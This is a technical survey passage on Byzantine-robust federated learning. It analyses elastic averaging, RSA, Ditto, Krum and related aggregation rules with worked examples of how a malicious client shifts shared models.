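Elastic averaging recovers from a single bad message faster than FedAvg does when clients take one local step per round. Suppose every client has the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, all the models are at 1, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 1$. One client wrongly reports 1000 once and then behaves honestly. The centre jumps to 50.95, but the clients' models are still at 1 and pull it back to about 6 within five more rounds. With FedAvg and one local step of the same size per round, the server's model would jump to 100.9 and still be near 78 five rounds later. FedAvg with long local training would recover faster than either, because each client would return to its own optimum in a single round.

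### Where the models settle under a lasting attack

Now suppose that the tenth client reports 1000 in every round, while the other nine keep training on $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. The models stop moving when the forces balance. For an honest model at $x$ and the centre at $c$, this means

$$(x-1) + \rho(x-c) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 9(x-c) + (1000-c) = 0.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$c = \frac{9 \times 1 + (1+\rho)\times 1000}{10+\rho}, \qquad x = \frac{1+\rho c}{1+\rho}.$$

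The centre is thus a weighted mean in which each honest client's optimum has weight 1 and the attacker's value has weight $1+\rho$. The attacker has more weight because the penalty moves honest models toward the centre but leaves the attacker's reported model unchanged. The models settle as follows for different penalty strengths.

| Strength of the tie, $\rho$ | Centre | Honest clients' models |
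|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 109.8 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 182.6 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 550.5 | 500.5 |

A weak penalty protects the honest clients' own models fairly well, although even at $\rho = 0.01$ they settle at twice the right value. The centre never gets closer to the right value than 100.9, the mean of nine ones and 1000. FedAvg can do better or worse than EASGD here. It settles at 100.9 if every honest client trains to its own optimum in each round, but near 527 if each takes a single step of size 0.1 from the server's model.

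The protection is only relative, because the errors grow in proportion to the attacker's distance. If the attacker reports 10,000 instead of 1000, the honest models at $\rho = 0.1$ settle at 100 instead of 10.9. A loose tie also means that honest clients learn less from each other, so a client with little data of its own loses much of the benefit of taking part. This might be an acceptable trade-off in a federation where people used their own personal models. But Zhang and colleagues measured success by the test error of the centre, which the attacker ruins.

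A smaller $\rho$ also slows the centre's drift. With $\eta = 0.05$ and all models starting at 1, the centre at $\rho = 1$ reaches 51 after one round, 123 after ten and 175 after fifty. At $\rho = 0.1$, it reaches 6, 41 and 97 after the same numbers of rounds. Someone watching the centre closely would have more rounds in which to stop the run, but the centre still eventually passes 100.

An attacker that adapts its reports can prevent the models from settling at all. Suppose it always reports a value $k$ times as far from 1 as the centre is, on the same side. The error then grows without limit once $k$ exceeds $1 + 9/(1+\rho)$, which is 5.5 for $\rho = 1$ and about 9.2 for $\rho = 0.1$. Zhang and colleagues did prove that EASGD is stable on the loss $\tfrac12 x^2$ when clients take turns, provided that

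$$0 \le \eta \le 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \le \alpha \le \frac{4-2\eta}{4-\eta}.$$

The condition doesn't depend on the number of clients, and $\eta = \alpha = 0.05$ satisfies it easily. But it assumes that every client follows the update rule, so although it rules out runaway oscillation among honest clients, it doesn't limit what a dishonest client can do.

### Changing the pull when a client fails

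The penalty need not pull the client and server models equally hard. *A Dynamic Weighting Strategy to Mitigate Worker Node Failure* (Xu and Carr, 2024) deals with a client that misses some contacts with the server and then returns with an outdated model. Xu and Carr want the server model to correct that client's model strongly, while the client's model hardly affects the server model.

Xu and Carr use a change in distance as their trigger. For each client, they compute the logarithm of the distance between its model and an estimate of the server's model. The score $a$ is a weighted average of the changes between the most recent values, so a negative score means that the client has been getting closer to the server's model. They observed that a failed client's score turns negative within a few steps, whereas a working client's score is usually small and positive. This is probably because a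 client drifts away while it is out of contact and the server's model pulls it back when it returns.

If the score is zero or positive, both ends move by the usual fraction $\alpha$. If it is below a negative threshold $k$, the client moves all the way to the centre and the centre doesn't move. Between the two, the fractions change linearly:

$$h_{\text{client}} = 1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{k}(a-k), \qquad h_{\text{centre}} = \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{k}\,a.$$

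This example uses $\alpha = 0.1$, an illustrative $k = -1$, and a score based only on the latest change. If a client's distance falls from 2 to 1, its score is −0.69. The client then moves 72% of the way to the centre, and the centre moves only 3% of the way to the client.

Xu and Carr simulated four or eight clients on one machine, trained a small network on handwritten digits, and blocked a third of all contacts with the server. They combined elastic averaging with AdaHessian, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and gave the clients some data in common. Averaged over three runs, the dynamic method was more accurate than the same setup with a fixed $\alpha$. It was nearly as accurate as a version in which they adjusted the weights by hand, as if they knew in advance when each client would fail. They assumed that clients had similar data and tested only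 missed contacts, not false messages.

An attacker can avoid this trigger without trying. In the ten-client example, a client that jumps from 1.1 to 1000 increases its distance from the centre, so its score is strongly positive and it keeps its full weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the centre moves from 1.0 to 100.9. If the client repeats 1000 before another client contacts the server, its distance falls from 999 to 899.1 and its score is −0.11, which reduces its weight from 0.1 to about 0.09. The client can avoid this reduction by always reporting a value 999 above the current centre, so that its distance never shrinks and each contact moves the centre up by another 99.9. A threshold closer to zero would penalise the repeated 1000 more heavily but wouldn't affect an attacker who keeps moving away.

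The rule may even treat honest clients as failed, because it takes a shrinking distance from the centre as evidence of failure. After an attack moves the centre away from honest clients, their distances shrink as the centre recovers. Suppose an honest client's distance falls from 100 to 40. With the same settings, its score is −0.92, so the rule moves the client 92% of the way to the corrupted centre and moves the centre less than 1% of the way towards the client.

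Xu and Carr suggest getting the estimate of the server's model from other clients, since communication among clients is faster. This seems to leave the clients to compute the score. If so, a Byzantine client could ignore it.

### Elastic Aggregation: scaling updates by sensitivity

"Elastic" means something quite different in other methods. *Towards Heterogeneous Clients with Elastic Federated Learning* (2021) adds an "elastic term" to each client's training objective and compresses the messages. *Elastic Aggregation for Federated Optimization* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) stretches or shrinks each parameter's update at the server to reduce client drift, the pull of dissimilar clients towards their own optima.

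Before training in a round, each client measures how sensitive the network is to each parameter. It sets aside some of its examples, runs them through the network, and computes the gradient of the squared length of the output. A running average of the absolute gradient for parameter $j$ is that parameter's sensitivity. This needs no labels. The client then trains as usual and sends both its change to the model, $\Delta_k$, and its sensitivities, $\Omega_k$. The server averages both with weights $w_k$, in proportion to the clients' amounts of data, and scales each parameter's mean change:

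$$\Delta^{j} = \zeta^{j} \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k^{j}, \qquad \zeta^{j} = 1 + \tau - \frac{\Omega^{j}}{\max_l \Omega^{l}}.$$

Here $\Omega^j$ is the average sensitivity of parameter $j$, and the maximum runs over the parameters in the same layer. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5, so $\zeta^j$ is 0.5 for the most sensitive parameter in a layer and close to 1.5 for one that hardly affects the output. At this setting, the server enlarges the updates of about three-quarters of the parameters.

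The gain was largest on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, where accuracy rose from 32.31% with plain averaging to 56.64%. On the other image tasks, the gain was between about 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. None of these experiments included Byzantine clients, and a published test of the method under such an attack is hard to find, if one exists. Chen and colleagues call their method robust, but in *Supplementary Materials for Elastic Aggregation for Federated Optimization* (2023) they also list robustness as an advantage of FedAvg, so they can't mean resistance to arbitrary messages. Their convergence proof assumes every client computes unbiased gradients with limited variance.

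Lemma 1 doesn't apply as stated, because the weights $\zeta^j w_k$ depend on the sensitivities that clients report. But once a client fixes the sensitivities it reports, the rest of the calculation is linear in its update. An attacker who sees the other messages can therefore calculate $\zeta^j$ and make the server's result equal any target. Without them, the attacker still knows that $\zeta^j$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for ordinary sensitivities. If the ten values in the running example are changes to one parameter, the server's result lies between about 50 and 151, depending on how sensitive the parameter is, compared with 100.9 for the plain mean.

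The attacker can also manipulate the server's update through the sensitivities it reports. Suppose a layer has two parameters, the nine honest clients report sensitivities of 1 and 0.5, and the attacker reports −19 and −104.5. With equal weights, the averages are −1 and −10, the maximum is −1, and the scaling factors are 0.5 and −8.5. The server then reverses the second parameter's mean update and enlarges it more than eightfold, even if the attacker's own update looks normal. The server can easily prevent this by rejecting negative sensitivities, since a true sensitivity is an average of absolute values, but the size of the attacker's update would still have no limit.

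### FedElasticNet: two penalties on each client's change

The "elastic net" is a method from regression that Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005. It adds two penalties to the loss, one on the squares of the coefficients and one on their absolute values. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *Communication-Efficient and Drift-Robust Federated Learning via Elastic Net*, apply the same two penalties to the change that a client makes to the server's model. In their method, FedElasticNet, client $k$ receives the model $\theta'$ and looks for

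$$\theta_k = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_k(\theta) + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_1,$$

where $L_k$ is its own loss, the squared penalty limits drift, and the absolute-value penalty sets many small changes to exactly zero, so the client has fewer numbers to send.

Kim and colleagues combined these penalties with several existing federated methods and got the best results with FedDyn, which corrects each client's objective each round so that the clients' optima line up with the common one. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed labels, the combination sent about a sixth as many nonzero numbers as FedDyn alone over 200 rounds, with almost the same accuracy. Their experiments varied the data and the share of participating clients but included no attack.

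In the simplest version, the server adds the weighted mean of the clients' changes to its model, so Lemma 1 applies directly. The penalties are part of the clients' training, so a Byzantine client can leave them out. An absolute-value penalty can limit a client's influence when the server's update is derived from that penalty, but here the server only averages the changes.

Like the spring in EASGD, the squared penalty also holds honest clients close to a server model that the attacker has already moved. If nine honest clients have the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and the tenth always returns the model 1000, the balance equations are the ones above with $\lambda_2$ in place of $\rho$, apart from a tiny shift due to $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the server's model would settle near 182.6. Kim and colleagues used a $\lambda_2$ of 0.0001 or less with this penalty, which would put the server's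 model at about 100.9.

The version built on SCAFFOLD, another method against drift, gives the attacker an additional way to interfere. Its clients also send correction terms. The server adds these up with fixed weights, and every honest client uses the total to adjust its local gradients in later rounds. A false correction therefore affects the honest clients' training directly, as well as the server's sum.

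With FedDyn, the server's calculation is not quite linear. The server keeps a running correction $h$, and with $m$ clients in total and the set $P$ taking part, it computes

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{k\in P}\Delta_k - \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{k\in P}\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_k), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{k\in P}\theta_k - \frac{h}{\lambda_2}.$$

The sign term is bounded, but it is tiny, and the server adds it to the linear terms instead of using it in their place. Suppose the ten values are changes to a model at 0, $h$ starts at 0, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 0.0001 and 0.01, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The mean and the correction each contribute 100.9, and the signs contribute 0.01. The new model is about 201.8, twice what plain averaging would give. The server also carries $h$ into later rounds, so one false message keeps shifting the model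 until later updates cancel it.

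## RSA: limiting each client to a fixed influence

A penalty on the absolute distance between a client's model and the server's pulls them together equally hard however far apart they are, unlike the squared penalty in elastic averaging. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) built Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation (RSA) on this property, and analysed and tested it against Byzantine clients. Clients keep their own models from round to round, as in elastic averaging, but each client can move any parameter of the server's model by only a small fixed amount per round.

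### The objective and its update rules

Let $x_0$ be the server's model, $x_i$ the model of client $i$, and $H$ the set of honest clients. RSA looks for the models that solve

$$\min_{x_0,\,\{x_i\}} \; \sum_{i \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_i,\xi_i)\big] + \lambda\,\| x_i - x_0 \|_1 \Big) + f_0(x_0).$$

Here $F(x_i,\xi_i)$ is the client's loss on a random batch $\xi_i$. The penalty adds up the absolute differences between the two models' parameters, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The last term, $f_0$, is a loss the server applies to its own model, typically a small multiple of its squared length. The sum leaves out Byzantine clients because they can always hide or misreport their data, so no method could fit that data.

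The server doesn't know which clients are in $H$, so it applies the same rule to every message. With step size $\eta$ and $g_i$ for client $i$'s gradient, the updates are

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\,\big( g_i + \lambda\,\text{sign}(x_i - x_0) \big), \qquad x_0 \leftarrow x_0 - \eta\,\Big( \nabla f_0(x_0) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sign}(x_0 - x_i) \Big).$$

The sign function works on each parameter separately. It gives 1 for a positive difference, −1 for a negative one, and any value between −1 and 1 when the difference is zero. Apart from $f_0$, the server only counts how many client values lie above its own and how many lie below, then moves towards the larger group, much like a search for the coordinate-wise median.

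A Byzantine client can send any model, but the server uses only the signs, so the client moves each parameter by at most $\eta\lambda$ per round. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, reports of 10 and 1000 each move the server's model by 0.025. In the elastic averaging example, the report of 1000 moved the centre by about 50.

The limit also slows honest clients down. If nine honest models lie above the server's and an attacker pulls it down, the server's model rises by 0.2 per round at these settings regardless of distance, so it would need 500 rounds to rise by 100.

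### Where the models settle under attack

Suppose $n-f$ honest clients have the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, the server has no loss of its own, and $f$ attackers always report a value far above 1. While attackers are a minority, the server's model settles at the same value as the honest models. If it were above them, more clients would pull it down than up, and if it were below them, every client would pull it up. When the server's model equals the honest models, the sign function can take a value between −1 and 1.

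Let $s$ be the value of $\text{sign}(x_0 - x_i)$ for each honest client at that point. The forces on the server and on an honest client balance when

$$(n-f)\,s - f = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x-1) - \lambda s = 0,$$

which gives

$$x_0 = x = 1 + \frac{\lambda f}{n-f}.$$

With one attacker in ten and $\lambda = 0.5$, the models settle at about 1.056, whether the attacker reports 10 or 1000. Two attackers in ten would move them to 1.125, and four to 1.333.

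In an actual run, the server's model jumps back and forth across the honest models instead of settling on them. With one attacker among ten clients, it is above them in about five rounds out of nine and below them in the other four, so it pulls each honest model upward by a net $\lambda/9$ on average. The jumps shrink only if the step size does, so Li, Xu and colleagues reduce it during training.

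A majority of attackers can move the server's model to the value they choose, but only slowly. With six attackers among ten clients and the settings above, the model climbs by 0.05 per round, so it would take about 20,000 rounds to reach a value of 1000. The honest clients' own models stop at 1.5 because the penalty never pulls them with a force greater than $\lambda$. Under elastic averaging with $\rho = 1$, a single attacker among ten clients moved the honest models to 91.8.

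RSA limits the attackers' force, but how far that force moves the models depends on how sharply the honest loss curves. If the honest loss is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(x-1)^2$, the shift is $\lambda f/((n-f)\mu)$. With $\mu = 0.01$, one attacker in ten moves the models to about 6.6, compared with 1.056 when $\mu = 1$. Neural networks often have directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and a small constant force could move the model a long way in those directions.

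### Choosing λ

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more when honest clients have different data. In the ten-client example, suppose each honest client's loss is lowest at its own value, from 0.6 to 1.4, while the attacker always reports 1000. With no server loss, the models settle as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Server's model | Honest clients' models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.056 | all 1.056 |
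| 5 | 1.56 | all 1.56 |
| 50 | 6.56 | all 6.56 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the tie is too weak to make the clients agree. Most stay close to their own optima, and the server's model ends at 1.05, the median of the ten values. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the clients agree on a model equal to the honest mean plus $\lambda/9$. RSA behaves like a median when the tie is weak and like an average of the honest clients when it is strong, but a stronger tie also gives the attacker more influence. The median is close to the honest mean here because the honest values are symmetric. If they were skewed, the two could be far apart.

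Li, Xu and colleagues prove that, without attackers, the penalised problem has the same solution as ordinary training on the honest clients' data when $\lambda$ is above a threshold $\lambda_0$. This threshold is the largest absolute entry in any honest client's gradient at that solution. In the example it is 0.4, because the clients at 0.6 and 1.4 have gradients of 0.4 and −0.4 at the honest mean. When the attacker pulls the common model away from the client at 0.6, full agreement needs a $\lambda$ of at least 0.45.

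Heterogeneity thus affects RSA through $\lambda_0$. If honest clients have identical data and the server has no loss of its own, all their gradients are zero at the optimum, so even a tiny $\lambda$ is enough. The more their data differ, the larger $\lambda$ must be, which also increases each attacker's influence.

Li, Xu and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ slightly below $\lambda_0$, which gives up some agreement to reduce the attackers' influence. But nobody knows $\lambda_0$ in advance, since it depends on the solution training is meant to find. In their experiment with eight attackers among 20 clients, accuracy fell at both extremes of $\lambda$.

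The penalty can also use other norms. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, each client's total pull has length at most $\lambda$, whereas the absolute-value version allows a pull of up to $\lambda$ on every parameter. The two versions were about equally accurate in the RSA experiments. A version that penalised only the largest difference was less accurate, because it needed a much larger $\lambda$ to bring the clients together.

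### The convergence theorem

The proof assumes that every honest client's expected loss and the server's loss $f_0$ are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Their gradients must also change at a limited rate, and the sampling noise must have limited variance. If $\lambda \ge \lambda_0$ and the step size eventually shrinks as $\bar\eta/t$, then after enough rounds

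$$\mathbb{E}\,\| x^t - x^* \|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{t} + \bar\eta\,\frac{\lambda^2 f^2 d}{\epsilon}.$$

The vector $x^t$ contains the server's model and all the honest clients' models in round $t$, and $x^*$ contains copies of the best model for the honest data. $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\epsilon$ is positive and must stay below a limit set by the curvature of $f_0$. A smaller $\lambda$ adds a further error from the gap between the penalised problem and the original one.

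The $C/t$ term vanishes with training, as it would without attackers. The other term remains and grows with the square of the number of attackers, but it doesn't depend on the size of their messages.

The theorem doesn't require an honest majority because the server loss $f_0$ keeps the error finite even when attackers outnumber honest clients. In the example with six attackers in ten, adding a server loss of $0.005x^2$ would stop the server's model at 100, where the pull of $f_0$ balances the attackers' two extra votes. The error is finite, as the theorem guarantees, but the model is useless. The theorem doesn't apply to the worked examples above, because they have no server loss.

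Even where the guarantee applies, it can be too weak to be informative. Li, Xu and colleagues used a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ in their experiments, and they prove a similar bound on the objective itself for that step size. The lasting term in that bound is $\lambda^2 f^2 d/(2\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon$ below 0.01 for the server loss they chose. With $\lambda = 0.07$, eight attackers and 7,840 weights, this term is more than 120,000. By comparison, a model with all its weights at zero, which guesses evenly among ten digits, has a total loss of only about 28 over the twelve honest clients. The proof in effect uses only $f_0$ to limit how far the attackers can move the server's model, and ignores the honest clients' pull in the other direction. The case for RSA therefore has to rest mostly on the experiments.

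### The original experiments

The 2018 tests used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and softmax regression, a linear classifier far simpler than a neural network. Four or eight of the 20 clients were Byzantine. Li, Xu and colleagues compared RSA with ordinary gradient averaging, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the messages.

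With the images split at random, RSA stayed close to attack-free training when attackers filled their messages with the value 100. This attack was weak, and plain averaging also worked under it, because adding the same number to every weight raises the scores of all ten digits equally and doesn't change the classifier's answer. Averaging failed when attackers sent −4 times their true message or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10,000. Under both of those attacks, RSA was about as accurate as the geometric median and took much less time per round, because it only has to compute signs.

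RSA's advantage was clearest when the clients had different data. Each pair of clients held the images of one digit, and every attacker copied the message of the same honest client. Four attackers made two digits unavailable, so the best possible accuracy was about 80%. Krum failed, and RSA beat both medians. With eight attackers, the best possible accuracy was about 60%, and RSA came close to it while Krum and both medians failed.

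By then, 10 of the 20 messages concerned a single digit: eight copies, the original, and the message from the other client with that digit. A rule based on where gradients cluster will favour that digit. A fairly strong tie ($\lambda = 0.5$) probably helped RSA, because it makes the server's model behave more like an honest average than a median.

But Li, Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for different tests. They used 0.5 here, but against sign flipping they used 0.07 for four attackers and 0.01 for eight. In practice, a server's operator wouldn't know how many attackers there were or what they were sending, so couldn't tune $\lambda$ this way.

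### One-bit messages and neural networks

RSA did much worse in a later test on neural networks. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) compared it with the paper's own method, PRoBit+, which also ties client models to the server's. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 50 clients each held images from six of the ten classes, and 10% of the clients were Byzantine. The final accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

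| Attack | RSA | PRoBit+ | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| Own update times −5 | 47.2 | 51.1 | 64.2 |
| Updates chosen to cancel the honest ones | 15.1 | 49.0 | 64.0 |
| Copies of one honest client's update | 17.7 | 56.7 | 63.9 |

The step size may explain part of RSA's poor results. As Lan and colleagues describe their version, the server adds up the clients' signs and multiplies the total by 0.01. If all 50 clients agreed, they would move a parameter by 0.5 in one round, a large change for a neural network weight. In the main 2018 tests, 20 clients could move a parameter by at most 0.006. Lan and colleagues attribute RSA's large swings during training to its dependence on a manually chosen step size.

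PRoBit+ uses a squared penalty in the clients' training and instead limits each client's influence through the messages it sends. For each parameter, a client sends one random bit. If its value differs from the server's by $\Delta$, the bit is 1 with probability $(b+\Delta)/(2b)$ and otherwise −1, where $b$ is at least as large as any honest difference. The server averages the bits and multiplies by $b$. The result equals the mean difference in expectation, so a small difference has little effect, whereas in RSA even a tiny difference has as much effect as a large one.

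An attacker can choose its bit but can send only one per parameter. Lan and colleagues prove that attackers shift the expected result by at most $2bf/n$ for each parameter. If the ten values in the running example are such differences and $b = 2$, the attacker can move the expected result anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1, the same range as with clipping at length 2. The random bits add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in this example. More clients would reduce the noise, but not the shift caused by a fixed share of attackers.

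Their convergence analysis covers non-convex losses, which RSA's theorem doesn't, and the one-bit messages are 32 times smaller than full-precision ones. The geometric median was still more accurate under all four attacks at this attacker share. The server normally adjusts $b$ using clients' votes on whether their loss has fallen, but attackers could vote falsely, so Lan and colleagues kept $b$ fixed when they tested PRoBit+ under attack.

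Qing Ling, one of RSA's developers, has since worked on a successor, described in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), that also handles non-convex losses. It replaces RSA's sign rule at the server with one based on the Huber function, whose pull grows with distance up to a threshold and then stays constant. The server adapts the threshold during training.

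### Ditto: protecting the clients' own models

If each person uses their own model, it may be enough to protect those models and let the server's model fail. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have every client train two models. One takes part in ordinary federated training and contributes to the shared model $w$. The other, $v_k$, never leaves the client, which trains it to minimise

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\| v_k - w \|^2.$$

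The shared model influences the personal models but isn't affected by them. The client can choose $\lambda$ by testing its personal model on held-out data. If the shared model is corrupted, a small $\lambda$ lets the client mostly ignore it.

For any fixed $\lambda$, though, the squared penalty doesn't limit the damage, as in elastic averaging. If plain averaging has put the shared model at 100.9, an honest client whose own optimum is 1 ends up at about 10 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 51 for $\lambda = 1$. RSA's penalty would keep that client within $\lambda$ of its own optimum.

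For a simple estimation problem, Li, Hu and colleagues work out the best strength exactly. Each client has $m$ noisy observations, with variance $\sigma^2$, of its own true value. The honest clients' true values vary around a common mean with variance $\tau^2$, and the attackers' values vary around the same mean with a larger variance $\tau_a^2$. The best strength is then

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{n\tau^2 + \frac{f}{n-1}\,(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2)}.$$

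With ten clients, $\sigma^2/m = \tau^2 = 0.1$ and no attackers, $\lambda^*$ is 1. One attacker with $\tau_a^2 = 100$ reduces it to about 0.08, and four reduce it to about 0.02. The formula shows why a client should rely less on the shared model when attacks get stronger, but it assumes that attackers' errors scatter evenly around the truth, whereas a Byzantine client could push in one direction every time.

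The experiments included attackers who scaled up their updates to dominate the average. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the average accuracy on honest clients (in per cent) was as follows.

| Share of attackers | Shared model from plain averaging | Each client trains alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| 10% | 51.7 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| 15% | 48.7 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
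| 20% | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto protected honest clients well at first, but when 20% of clients were attackers, the honest ones would have done slightly better training alone. Its advantage lasted longer under weaker attacks. When 80% of clients trained on randomly relabelled data, Ditto still reached 67.2%, compared with 60.7% for clients training alone.

Across all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about six percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust alternative. The comparison somewhat favours Ditto, because the alternatives produced one shared model for clients with different data, and Ditto beats a shared model even without an attack. Li, Hu and colleagues also assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong, and gave them smaller values of $\lambda$ to choose from if it was.

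Ditto trains each personal model alongside the shared one from the start. Under the scaling attack, this worked better than fine-tuning the final shared model, perhaps because the personal model can learn from the shared model before the latter is badly corrupted. Since Ditto works with any method for training the shared model, the server can also defend that model directly. In a separate comparison on FEMNIST, where 10% of clients used the scaling attack, adding clipping at the server raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. But when 80% of clients had false labels, clipping lowered it from 66.9% to 64.5%.

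### How much to rely on the shared model

A robust server rule still leaves each client with the question of how far to trust the shared result. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study this with a weighted average instead of a distance penalty. For estimating a mean, a client gives weight $1-\lambda$ to its own estimate and $\lambda$ to the result of an (f, κ)-robust rule. They derive an upper bound on the client's error, which is smallest at

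$$\lambda^* = \frac{v}{(\kappa+1)\,v + D_i^2 + \kappa\,\Delta^2}, \qquad v = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between the client's true mean and the average of the honest clients' true means, and $\Delta^2$ is the average of $D_i^2$ over honest clients. Suppose the honest values in the ten-client example are true means, $\sigma^2/m$ is 0.1, and the server's rule has $\kappa = 1/8$, the lowest possible value. The client at 1.0 should give the shared result a weight of about 0.82, and the client at 1.4 a weight of about 0.33. In practice, a client doesn't know its $D_i$, so it would have to estimate the right weight from its data.

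In a simulation with 600 clients, 150 of them attackers, the best weight halved the error compared with using local data alone. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues also analyse binary classification and conclude that full collaboration is usually not the best choice when honest clients' data differ noticeably and some clients are Byzantine. If the local task is simple enough, a client may do better by ignoring the others altogether.

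## Krum, medians and trimmed means

RSA limits a client's influence by changing how every client trains, whereas Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean change only how the server combines the clients' messages. These rules assume that most messages come from honest clients with similar data, so a vector near most of the messages should be close to the mean of the honest ones.

### Krum step by step

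Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum for Byzantine clients and named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server needs to know $f$, the number of Byzantine clients, or at least an upper limit on it. It begins by computing the squared distance between every pair of vectors. For each client $i$, it then takes the $n-f-2$ vectors closest to $V_i$, which are that client's neighbours $N_i$, and adds up their squared distances to get a score:

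$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \| V_i - V_j \|^2.$$

The result is the vector with the lowest score. If several clients tie, the server takes the vector from the one with the lowest client number. The method requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it allows at most three attackers among ten clients, or 48 among 100.

In the ten-client example, $f = 1$ and each client has seven neighbours. The scores are as follows.

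| Value sent | Krum score |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 or 1.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 or 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 1000 | about 7 million |

Three clients tie for the lowest score. If the clients are numbered in order of their values, Krum returns 0.9. The tie comes from the example's even spacing, and exact ties would be very rare with real gradients.

Krum's computing time grows in proportion to $n^2(d + \log n)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $d$ is the number of parameters. With 100 clients and a million parameters, the server compares 4,950 pairs of vectors and computes about five billion differences per round. The plain mean needs about a hundred million additions.

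### Why Krum leaves out distant vectors

The simpler rule of choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others fails in the earlier example with two attackers, where the first sent 1000 and the second sent 100.9. The rule selects the second attacker, whose total is about 898,000, because the best honest total, for the client that sent 1.4, is about 1,007,000. Nearly all of each total is the squared distance to 1000. The second attacker is about 100 closer to 1000 than the honest clients are, which lowers its total by far more than being about 100 away from each of them raises it. With more attackers, all but one can move the mean wherever they like while the last one sends the mean itself, which the rule then selects.

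Krum still selects an honest client under this attack. With 11 clients and $f = 2$, each client again has seven neighbours, so every other client's score excludes the value 1000. The second attacker's score is then about 69,700, while the best honest score is still 0.44.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered examining every group of $n-f$ vectors and keeping the one with the smallest diameter. This is more robust than adding up all the distances, but with 100 clients and 48 attackers there are about $10^{29}$ groups.

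Krum can still select a Byzantine vector, but only if it is close to honest ones. Each vector's score leaves out the $f+1$ other vectors farthest from it, and at most $f$ of those are Byzantine. An honest client's score therefore leaves out at least one honest vector, which is at least as far away as every neighbour the score counts. This means that every distance in the score is bounded by the distance between two honest vectors. To be selected, a Byzantine vector needs a score no higher than any honest client's. Because $2f+2<n$, its neighbours also include at least one honest vector, so it can't be selected just for being close to other attackers.

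### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a guarantee about direction as well as distance. Let $g$ be the true gradient, and let honest clients send independent estimates of it with mean $g$. For an angle $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 90 degrees, a rule with result $F$ is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whatever the $f$ attackers send,

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0.$$

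The rule's output $F$ must, on average, have a positive component along the gradient, so that a small step reduces the loss. A second condition bounds the average of $\|F\|^r$ for $r = 2$, 3 and 4 in terms of similar averages for honest estimates. This excludes rules that are right on average but occasionally return an enormous vector.

Krum meets the definition only if the honest gradients are accurate enough. Suppose their average squared distance from $g$ is $d\sigma^2$, so that $\sigma$ is the typical noise in one parameter. Krum is resilient if $2f+2<n$ and

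$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}.$$

The angle is then given by $\sin\alpha = \eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma/\|g\|$.

With one attacker among ten clients, $\eta$ is about 4.8, so the typical error of an honest gradient must be less than 21% of the gradient's length. With 48 attackers among 100 clients, $\eta$ is about 346 and the limit falls to 0.3%. If the honest values in the ten-client example are noisy estimates of a gradient of 1.0, their spread of 0.26 exceeds the 21% limit, but Krum still returns a good value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller $\eta$ would be enough.

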